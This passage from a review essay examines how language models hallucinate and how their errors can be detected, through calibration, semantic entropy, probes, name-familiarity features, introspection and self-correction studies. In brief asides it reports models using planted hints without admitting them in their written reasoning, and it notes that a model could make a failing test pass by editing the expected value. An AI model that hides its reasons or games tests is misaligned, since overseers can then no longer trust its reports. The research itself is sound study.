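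*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) made the same case in *Nature*. In follow-up work by other researchers, *I-CALM* (2026) tries to encourage abstention without changing the underlying model, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) doesn't treat answering fewer questions as a failure without also considering how often the answers are wrong. This seems sensible, since a model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 48 right may be more useful than one that answers all 100 and gets 60 right.

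*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that some wrong answers are familiar human misconceptions that models reproduce, not random guesses. These misconceptions limit how much better scoring rules can achieve, because a model that is 95% confident in a popular myth would still answer under the 90% rule. The paper also warns that an automatic grader may reject a correct answer that is missing from its list.

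### Three sources of hallucination

Researchers often classify hallucinations by what they conflict with, such as the user's prompt or the facts. To decide whether a hallucination is a misrepresentation, it helps more to know how it arose. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, there are at least three possible explanations.

The model may be inaccurate, like a map with two stations swapped. Perhaps it learned that "Sydney" often occurs near "Australia" but not the difference between a country's largest city and its capital. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar fault in counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten trials. One difficulty is that a model receives the word as a few tokens, not separate letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out first and got the right answer, 1.

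The model may also have the right information but misapply it because it misidentifies the context. For example, it might normally produce "Canberra" but continue a sincere question as if it were the opening of a comic story. One would expect this kind of mistake if Kulveit and colleagues are right about missing context. They suggest presenting training documents in a more stable context and marking which words come from the user and which from the model.

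Finally, the model may have copied a mistake that appears in most of the relevant documents. This is the only one of the three cases in which the model can have zero divergence from the text.

| Source of the hallucination | Wrong about the text? | Wrong about the world? | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccurate model | usually | yes | more evidence or a better network |
| Misapplied model | yes, about how this text should continue | yes | clearer context |
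| Faithful copying | no | yes | corrected text, or feedback that rewards truth |

All three cases are errors if the target is the world, but if the target is text, only faithful copying involves no error. A model that only predicts text can therefore misrepresent its target when it hallucinates, but the error isn't that its answer is false.

We can't tell from the answer "Sydney" alone why the model gave it, just as the vodka drinker couldn't tell from an unexpected taste what to revise. If the answer changes to "Canberra" when the user adds that this is a geography exam, the model probably had the right information and misapplied it. But the new wording might have led it to copy better documents. To rule that out, researchers would have to examine the training text, which they can't do for many commercial models.

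## Signals inside language models that an answer is wrong

A user who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't tell from the answer "Sydney" that it is wrong. But researchers have found information about models' errors in the probabilities a model gives to other answers, in whether its answer changes when the user asks again, and in network activity that never shows up in the text.

This doesn't yet show that models detect their errors. Information can be present in a network without affecting the model's output. Even a signal that affects the output may reflect only the model's uncertainty, and a model can be confident in a false answer.

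### Confidence and calibration

The easiest signal to obtain is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers given a probability of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions and compared the probability the model gave to each option's letter with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also when the prompt included a few solved examples.

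Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model with additional training on human feedback also looked badly calibrated, because such training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Spreading its probabilities out again with a single fixed adjustment largely corrected this on three tests.

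Even perfect calibration may not help anyone find the errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives every answer a probability of 0.7, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the 30 wrong answers from the rest. Suppose another model gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 of them right, then gives the other 50 a probability of 0.5 and gets 25 right. It has the same accuracy and is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is much more informative because 25 of its 30 wrong answers are among those it gave 0.5.

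Researchers usually measure this difference with a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first model scores 0.5 and the second about 0.74.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models assess their own answers. After a model answered a question freely, the researchers showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 worked examples made it more useful, and on short questions it improved further when the prompt listed other answers the model had given. Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be right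 than its answers overall.

This procedure has the model judge whether its answer is true rather than how confident it is, but that isn't quite self-knowledge. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, the models could not tell their own words from words supplied by someone else. A model therefore assesses its own answer as it would anyone else's.

A third method estimates whether a model can answer a question before it proposes an answer. The researchers had a model answer each question 30 times and added an output to its network. They then trained the model to predict, from the question alone, the share of its answers that would be right. Here are the AUROC scores for the largest model after training on trivia alone, and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming.

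| Test | Trained on trivia alone | Trained on four kinds of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over well to arithmetic but hardly at all to story completion. The broader training also helped with maths word problems, which were new to the model in both cases.

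To check whether the model had learned only which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of roughly equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so part of the signal seems specific to the model. These models are long out of date, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers have kept using the methods as baselines.

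### Disagreement between answers

A model that has to guess will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to find confabulations, their term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model asked exactly the same question about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right target and sometimes the wrong one.

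Simply counting different answers would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. The method therefore has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
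3. The researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

In the main version, P(c) comes from the probabilities the model gave its answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it works when the model's probabilities aren't available.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. On the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

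−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.898.

If we had grouped the answers by wording instead of meaning, and all ten had been worded differently, each would have formed its own group and the entropy would have been ln 10, or 2.303. This is the maximum for ten answers, so the model would have looked as uncertain as if it had named ten different cities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, internet searches and simple maths. On average, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without regard to meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the network's final activity scored 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question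 absent from its training data. Semantic entropy avoids this weakness because it isn't trained on examples of errors.

The grouping can go wrong. In one case, a model sometimes dated a television service's launch to 1 October 1998 and sometimes just to 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, although both answers were right.

Disagreement among a model's answers isn't always a sign of ignorance. Kadavath and colleagues mention a request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, meaning one that is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A model that knew exactly which numbers were composite could give ten different correct answers, and so have the highest possible semantic entropy. Picking numbers at random would also give a correct answer about three quarters of the time, even if the model didn't know which numbers were composite.

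A more serious limitation is that the formula has no term for truth. Here are the results for five sets of ten answers about Australia's capital.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Canberra | 0 | 0% |
| 10 Sydney | 0 | 100% |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 0.898 | 40% |
| 6 Sydney, 3 Canberra, 1 Melbourne | 0.898 | 70% |
| 10 different cities, including Canberra | 2.303 | 90% |

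Swapping "Canberra" and "Sydney" in the sampled answers doesn't change their entropy, so the method can't tell a model that always gives the right answer from one that always gives the same wrong answer. It works to the extent that right answers tend to agree and wrong ones tend to differ from each other. This is often true for questions about birthdays, but not for questions where the model has learned a popular misconception, because it then makes the same mistake in every sample.

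Asking the model the same question more times doesn't help, because more answers only give a better estimate of the same probabilities. If those probabilities favor a wrong answer, the extra answers will tend to repeat the error.

Repeated falsehoods limit how well the method can separate errors from right answers. Suppose 20% of a model's errors are the same every time and the other 80% vary. In the best case, every varying error has a higher entropy than every right answer, and the repeated errors tie with the right answers at zero. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If 40% of the errors were the same every time, the AUROC could be no higher than 0.8, however many times the model answered.

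Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to consistent errors. They also think confabulations must be a large share of all errors, because the trained classifier could have spotted other kinds too and still did worse than their method. This is some evidence, but the classifier may have done worse for other reasons, such as having only 400 training examples from each set of questions.

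Because the method succeeds, they suggest that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had shown, but "don't know they know". The entropy is calculated from ten separate runs of the model, whereas ordinary use involves only one. The probabilities that would produce the disagreement are present in that run, but the software picks one answer, and nothing in the procedure makes the model mention the others. The model has not detected anything, because outside software repeats the question, compares the meanings of the answers and calculates the entropy.

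### Classifiers that read a model's activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activity inside a network. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right, using two versions each of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b and ten sets of questions and tasks. They let the model answer each question freely, compared its answer with the correct one, and recorded the activity at a certain layer and word. The probe learned a weighted sum of the recorded values that separated right answers from wrong ones.

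Their main improvement was in choosing where to read the model's activity. Earlier probes usually read it at the end of the question or answer. Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the words that made the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". These are the AUROC scores for one of the models, Mistral-7b-instruct, with the better-scoring variant where they tried more than one.

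| Method | Trivia | Pronoun puzzles | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When researchers asked the model whether its answers to pronoun puzzles were right, its judgments were slightly less accurate than chance. A probe of the model's internal activity could separate right answers from wrong ones very well, so the activity contained information that the model didn't use in its judgments.

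The probes did much worse on tasks other than those they were trained on. Most scores were still above 0.5, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence that models represent truth in a general way, but the probes did little better than predictions based only on the probabilities of the answer's words. They generalized mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different tests of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model has several signals of truthfulness, each for a different skill.

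Their scoring was also generous. If a probe rated wrong answers higher than right ones on a new task, they counted this as a signal and reversed the score. That is a reasonable way to test whether the information is present, but someone who relied on the probe without knowing to reverse its ratings would keep the wrong answers and reject the right ones.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, proposes that information about whether an answer is wrong reaches a probe by two routes. One route depends on the question, and the researchers test it by blocking the flow of information from the question's key words. The other depends only on information in the model's answer. If this is right, a probe can sometimes detect that an answer is probably wrong without relying on the question.

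**Errors that a model repeats.** A probe doesn't need a model's answers to differ, so it could in principle detect a falsehood that the model gives every time. Orgad and colleagues had models answer each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to identify each pattern from a model's internal activity during a single answer. The probes did quite well on questions that led to many different answers, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90. On questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, they scored only 0.59 to 0.67, the lowest for any pattern in each of the four models. A plausible explanation is that a thoroughly learned falsehood produces much the same internal activity as a fact.

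The signal was still better than chance and could be useful. In another experiment, a probe picked the answer it rated most likely to be right from the 30 given to each question. For some groups of questions, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over the usual ways of choosing. The gains were large even where a model usually gave the same wrong answer, as long as the right one appeared at least once.

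Orgad and colleagues say that a model can encode the right answer and still generate a wrong one. Their results support this if "encode" means that a probe can tell the right answer from the wrong ones once the model has produced these answers. But it doesn't follow that the model could ever have made this comparison itself.

### What a successful probe shows

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for deciding whether part of a language model represents something. According to Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a pattern of activity represents a property if

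- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a strict definition. Her example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation requires that some state in the model carries information about parts of speech and that the rest of the model relies on that state. The state is incorrect if it leads the rest of the model to treat the word as a verb when it is a noun.

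Probes give evidence mainly about information, which is the easiest criterion to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a network's internal description of a sentence contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Calculation can't add information about the property, and under this assumption it doesn't lose any. Likewise, anyone who knows the facts can already tell from the words "The capital of Australia is Sydney" that the statement is false. A successful probe shows that the network's activity has made such information easy to read off, which is much less than detection.

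The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with error. Models tend to make more mistakes about obscure people, so a probe trained on trivia could score well by detecting obscurity. Such a probe would be of little use for arithmetic, which would help explain why probes transfer so poorly from one task to another. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether it behaves differently, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's experimenter does with the rat's map. Training a probe and using it to choose between finished answers doesn't change that activity.

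Some philosophers don't think the third criterion is needed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own account of belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) denies that misrepresentation helps explain failures in the way Harding thinks, and so leaves it out of its criteria. The criterion may be unnecessary if the aim is only to identify representations, but it is hard to do without for a signal about errors, because we want to know whether the signal itself is mistaken when it fails to warn of a wrong answer.

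### Features for familiar names

The best evidence that a model uses information about what it can answer comes from experiments on names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

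They then looked for differences inside the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", to a player called Wilson Brown and to a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for people, films, cities and songs.

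The experiment then altered these features, which an ordinary probe study does not do. The researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally refused to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every time, and it also refused to answer a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model invented facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

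These changes added activity about twice as large as the network's normal activity at that point, which might produce effects that never occur in normal use. But the researchers also removed the "unknown" feature altogether, and refusals became much less common. This is better evidence because it suggests that the model normally relies on the feature when it declines to answer.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain parts of the network called attention heads normally carry facts from the position of the name to where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the name was famous. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. The researchers suggest that later training gave an existing mechanism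 a new use.

Later research on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a related mechanism, in which features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. When researchers strengthened the familiar-name features during a question about an unknown man called Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Strengthening the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make it refuse a question about Michael Jordan, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

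The same research describes a mistake that arose naturally. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It seems to have recognised the name and answered without the fact it needed.

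This looks like misrepresentation in Harding's sense, because a state of the network led the model to proceed as though it could answer when it couldn't. But whether it is depends on what the state represents, which raises the disjunction problem again, this time for a state inside the model. The state was false if its content was *I can answer this question*, but true if its content was only *this name is familiar*, in which case the mistake came from treating familiarity as a sign of knowledge.

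An appeal to function gives some support to the first reading. Developers train chat models to decline questions they can't answer, and on this view that training gave the features the function of indicating whether the model can answer. The second reading seems more natural for the pretrained model, where the features only help to control recall. On either reading, the signal concerns the model's knowledge and not the truth of a particular answer, so it wouldn't flag a falsehood the model had learned about a famous person.

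Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when a chat model does answer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732, using activity from before the answer began. The model answered the questions despite this signal. The same feature is active in ordinary text about things nobody has found out or made public, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation, so it seems to represent the unknown in general, including things unknown to people.

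### Asking a model about its own states

A model could use a signal in its answers without being able to report it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a model whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features had a large effect on refusals but shifted this reply only slightly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a similar gap in experiments where researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

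Lindsey (2025) tested models' reports about their internal states more directly. He added the pattern of activity for a concept to Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The models detected such changes with some success. For example, when the concept was text in capital letters, a model could report an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which follows Lindsey's definition, a report is introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must stay inside the model, so a report based on something odd in the model's own earlier text doesn't qualify. The report must also come from a representation of the state rather than from translating the state directly into words.

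The last condition is by far the hardest to test. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeded some threshold. The rule's reports would often be right and would depend on the model's internal state, but nothing in the rule would represent that state as altered. Shea's claim about dopamine signals is hard to test for the same reason.

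Lindsey's trials were either normal or altered, so a model that could only detect that something was unusual would do as well as one that could detect a change to its internal activity. Singh and colleagues added control trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its internal activity was left alone. Four models with public weights often reported these as changes to their activity, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's model because only Anthropic can access it.

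They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that come from their own internal activity. In one, the label described whether a model's stored knowledge or a contradictory statement in the prompt influenced it more. Llama 3-70B predicted labels of one kind with 0.46 accuracy. A classifier given only the initial encodings of two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 0.50. The model could therefore have succeeded from the wording alone, without access to its internal states.

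Other results are more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to behave, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reports experiments that changed internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, and concludes that models process information about their state and regulate how they express it before they answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that light additional training enabled models to detect up to 95.5% of such changes with no false alarms, and to name the concept in 71.2% of cases. Without this training, models often notice that something is odd but name the wrong concept. Two surveys, *Agentic Large Language Models* and *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), call the evidence mixed.

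Even reliable introspection would leave many false answers undetected. In Lindsey's experiment, the model has to detect an unusual state that the researchers caused, whereas a model that repeats a common misconception is in a normal state. If it has learned that Australia's capital is Sydney, it might accurately report that it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.98, but the answer would still be wrong.

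## Correcting errors with and without outside feedback

On Gładziejewski's account, a system detects errors in its model by using the model to act and receiving input it didn't predict. A language model receives no such input when it rereads its own answer. If the account applies to language models, they should find few errors by rereading and more by running a program.

### Reviewing an answer with no new information

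Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested rereading on leading models of the time. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer and report any problems, and then answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). These are the percentages of right answers:

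| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With correct labels to guide the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

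Without labels, review never improved on the first answer. Accuracy dropped most for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and a request to review may itself push the model to change its answer.

The last column explains some earlier reports of success. In those studies, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review as soon as the two matched, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

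Under this rule, even guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If a program started from GPT-3.5's first answers and replaced each wrong one with a random untried option, it would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

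Huang and colleagues found another flaw in a study where models had to write text containing certain words. Revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the revision prompt explained the task better than the initial prompt did. With a better initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered this to 75.1.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same flaws in other work and concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself in general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, so the hard part was producing that feedback.

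Gładziejewski's account fits these results, but a simpler explanation is that the the same weights produce both the answer and the review, so the two are likely to share faults. For example, a model that has learned that Australia's capital is Sydney will probably check its answer against that falsehood.

### When a second look helps

Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a yes-or-no reading test, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

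Whether review helps depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h.

Llama-3.1-8B initially solved 230 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Review corrected 381 of the 1,089 wrong answers (r = 0.35) and spoiled 44 of the 230 right ones (h = 0.19), raising accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. But a model with the same r and h that started at 80% accuracy would lose about 8 points. With these rates, review helps only if initial accuracy is below about 65%.

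This gain may also be partly due to a poor first attempt. GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% on the same test in 2023, so Llama's initial 17.4% suggests that the first prompt, or a limit on answer length, held it back.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, provide better evidence that review can work. In one task, models chose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula came out true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by substituting the values. Review improved all five models on this task. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. Review turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice questions from a broader reasoning test, review changed 12.75% of Claude Haiku's answers from wrong to right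 and 13.25% from right to wrong.

The formula is part of the question and sets the standard for a correct answer, so the model can check its answer against it, whereas a question about Australia's capital contains no such standard. The model can detect errors in its answer to the formula question without a failed action. Bielecka's account describes these errors better, because the model has to find an inconsistency in information it already has.

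### Reasoning models that check and backtrack

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the successful kinds of working more likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards for one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, came from matching answers, running code and following a set format. During training it began to produce phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider".

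Reinforcement learning can also make a separate review worthwhile. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with a Gemini model whose accuracy on competition maths fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its answers. Training it to imitate successful corrections led to a gain of at most 1.8 points from review, partly because the trained model made different mistakes from those in the examples. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports a similar failure with artificial errors, even when the examples covered the plausible mistakes. Kumar and colleagues then rewarded the model for improving its own answers, using an answer checker during training but not afterwards. After this training, review raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's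 accuracy by 11.2.

It is less clear how much reasoning models gain from the checks in their working. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, comparing each answer a model reached in its working with the next one. Over 90% of the checks confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

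This method misses any mistake that a model corrects before giving its first answer, and such corrections may be common. *FoE* (2026) classified how reasoning models dealt with errors, and found true corrections in 67.1% of cases in first solutions, while fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common in later solutions. Kang and colleagues' result therefore mainly concerns checking a finished answer, which Huang and colleagues also tested. Such checking now helps a little on average, whereas it used to do harm.

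In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began a model's working with a passage that contained an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their working still led to a wrong one. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again. Another model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases.

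The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. On the original grade-school problems, the smallest R1 model's working led to a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time. In 1.9% of all cases, its working led to a wrong conclusion but its final answer was still right, so it recovered from about one in nine of its wrong conclusions. The other models did worse.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it excludes mistakes that a model corrects before the end of its working, so the model's remaining mistakes are ones it has already failed to catch. But there is also good reason to expect a difference, because a model that can add 3 and 4 has information that conflicts with a mistake inserted in that sum, whereas its own mistakes come from the same weights it would use to check them.

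A model's working can contain many signs of doubt but few corrections. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from versions that hardly ever produced the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the models. Models mostly acquire the word from text that contains this kind of working.

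Reinforcement learning made "wait" a better sign of error in a model that already used the word. The model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of inserted mistakes, up from 47.1%, but also after 25.4% of correct passages, up from 19.9%. If 5% of passages contained a mistake, about 13% of the passages followed by "wait" would contain one, compared with 11% before training.

Together, these studies refute the general claim that language models can't correct their reasoning without outside feedback. They give much weaker evidence that models can tell which of their finished answers are wrong, except where the question makes checking easy. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems and open models, so it may understate what the strongest current models can do. The models that learned to check their work had also received outside feedback earlier, from an answer checker that decided which attempts to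 reward.

### When the program runs

Kamoi and colleagues report that researchers widely agree models can correct their answers when they have reliable outside help, such as code interpreters, symbolic reasoners for logic problems, or search engines.

A search engine gives a model more text. That text would probably correct "Sydney", but it might instead repeat a misconception that was also common in the training text. The model's answer and the search results would then agree because they share a source. Running a program is a more independent check, because the result depends on what the computer does and not on what anyone has written about it.

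Kamoi and colleagues add that some studies allowed a search only during revision, although searching could also have improved the first answer. The gains in those studies may show only that documents are useful. This objection doesn't apply to running code, since a program has to exist before anyone can run it.

In an imaginary case, a user asks a language model for a Python program that rounds customers' ratings to the nearest whole star. The model writes a program that uses Python's built-in `round` function, and a test that checks whether a rating of 2.5 becomes 3. When a testing tool runs the program, the result is 2, because `round` rounds halves to the nearest even number. The test fails, and the tool adds "expected 3, got 2" to the conversation. The model then replaces `round` with a formula that adds 0.5 and drops the fraction, and the test passes.

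This is very close to what Gładziejewski describes. The model made a prediction, an action based on it failed, and the failure led to a revision. As in his account, a false prediction can go undetected if no test exposes it. If the test had used a rating of 3.5, the original program would have passed, because the nearest even number is 4.

Letting a model act and revise doesn't help if the model uses that opportunity poorly. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), models solved spatial puzzles one move at a time and could undo their moves. The models that benefited from this setup often undid moves. The two strongest models rarely did, and they performed worse than when they gave the whole solution at once.

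### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test, like a failed action on Gładziejewski's account, doesn't show whether the model is inaccurate or misapplied. The message "expected 3, got 2" could result from at least three faults.

| Where the fault lies | What went wrong | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code | The model has the right information about `round` but used the function anyway | Ask in a new conversation what `round(2.5)` gives, and the model answers 2 |
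| The model's beliefs about Python | The model treats `round` as rounding every half up | Ask the same question, and the model answers 3 |
| The test | The user wanted halves to go to the nearest even number, so 2 was right | Ask the user |

A faulty test is like the third possibility that Gładziejewski mentions, a mistake in comparing the predicted and actual signals.

Making the test pass doesn't show which fault there was. The new formula would make it pass in all three cases, including the one where the user wanted the old result. The model could also make it pass by changing the expected value from 3 to 2, or by adding a special rule that turns 2.5 into 3, but with that rule the code would still turn 4.5 into 4.

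More runs would give good evidence of how `round` treats halves: applying it to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gives 0, 2, 2 and 4. But no number of runs would show how the user wanted halves rounded. The model needs information about the user as well, because the program's target includes both what the user asked for and what Python does.

### Revising an answer and changing the weights

The model has corrected the program but not the fault that produced the error. Its weights stay fixed during the conversation, so if it treats `round` as rounding every half up, it may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

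A language model that repairs a program during a conversation is like Gładziejewski's robot A, which only corrects the movement it is making. The model becomes more like robot B, whose connections change, when developers train it on the results of running its programs, as they did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Training on test results doesn't remove the ambiguity. A failed test can lower the reward in the same way whether the fault is in the code, the model's beliefs or the test. Over many different programs, a false belief about `round` should cause failures that a correct one would avoid, so training can gradually weaken the false belief. But if many of the tests share a mistake, training will teach the model to write code that conforms to the mistake.

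### Which system detects the error

In the rounding example, the network wrote the program and the expected result. The testing tool ran the program and compared 2 with 3, and the network then wrote the revision. If the network represented `round` and got it wrong, the network and the tool together seem to meet Gładziejewski's condition, which a simple detector can satisfy. As with Facchin's robot, the mismatch alone doesn't establish that there was a representation.

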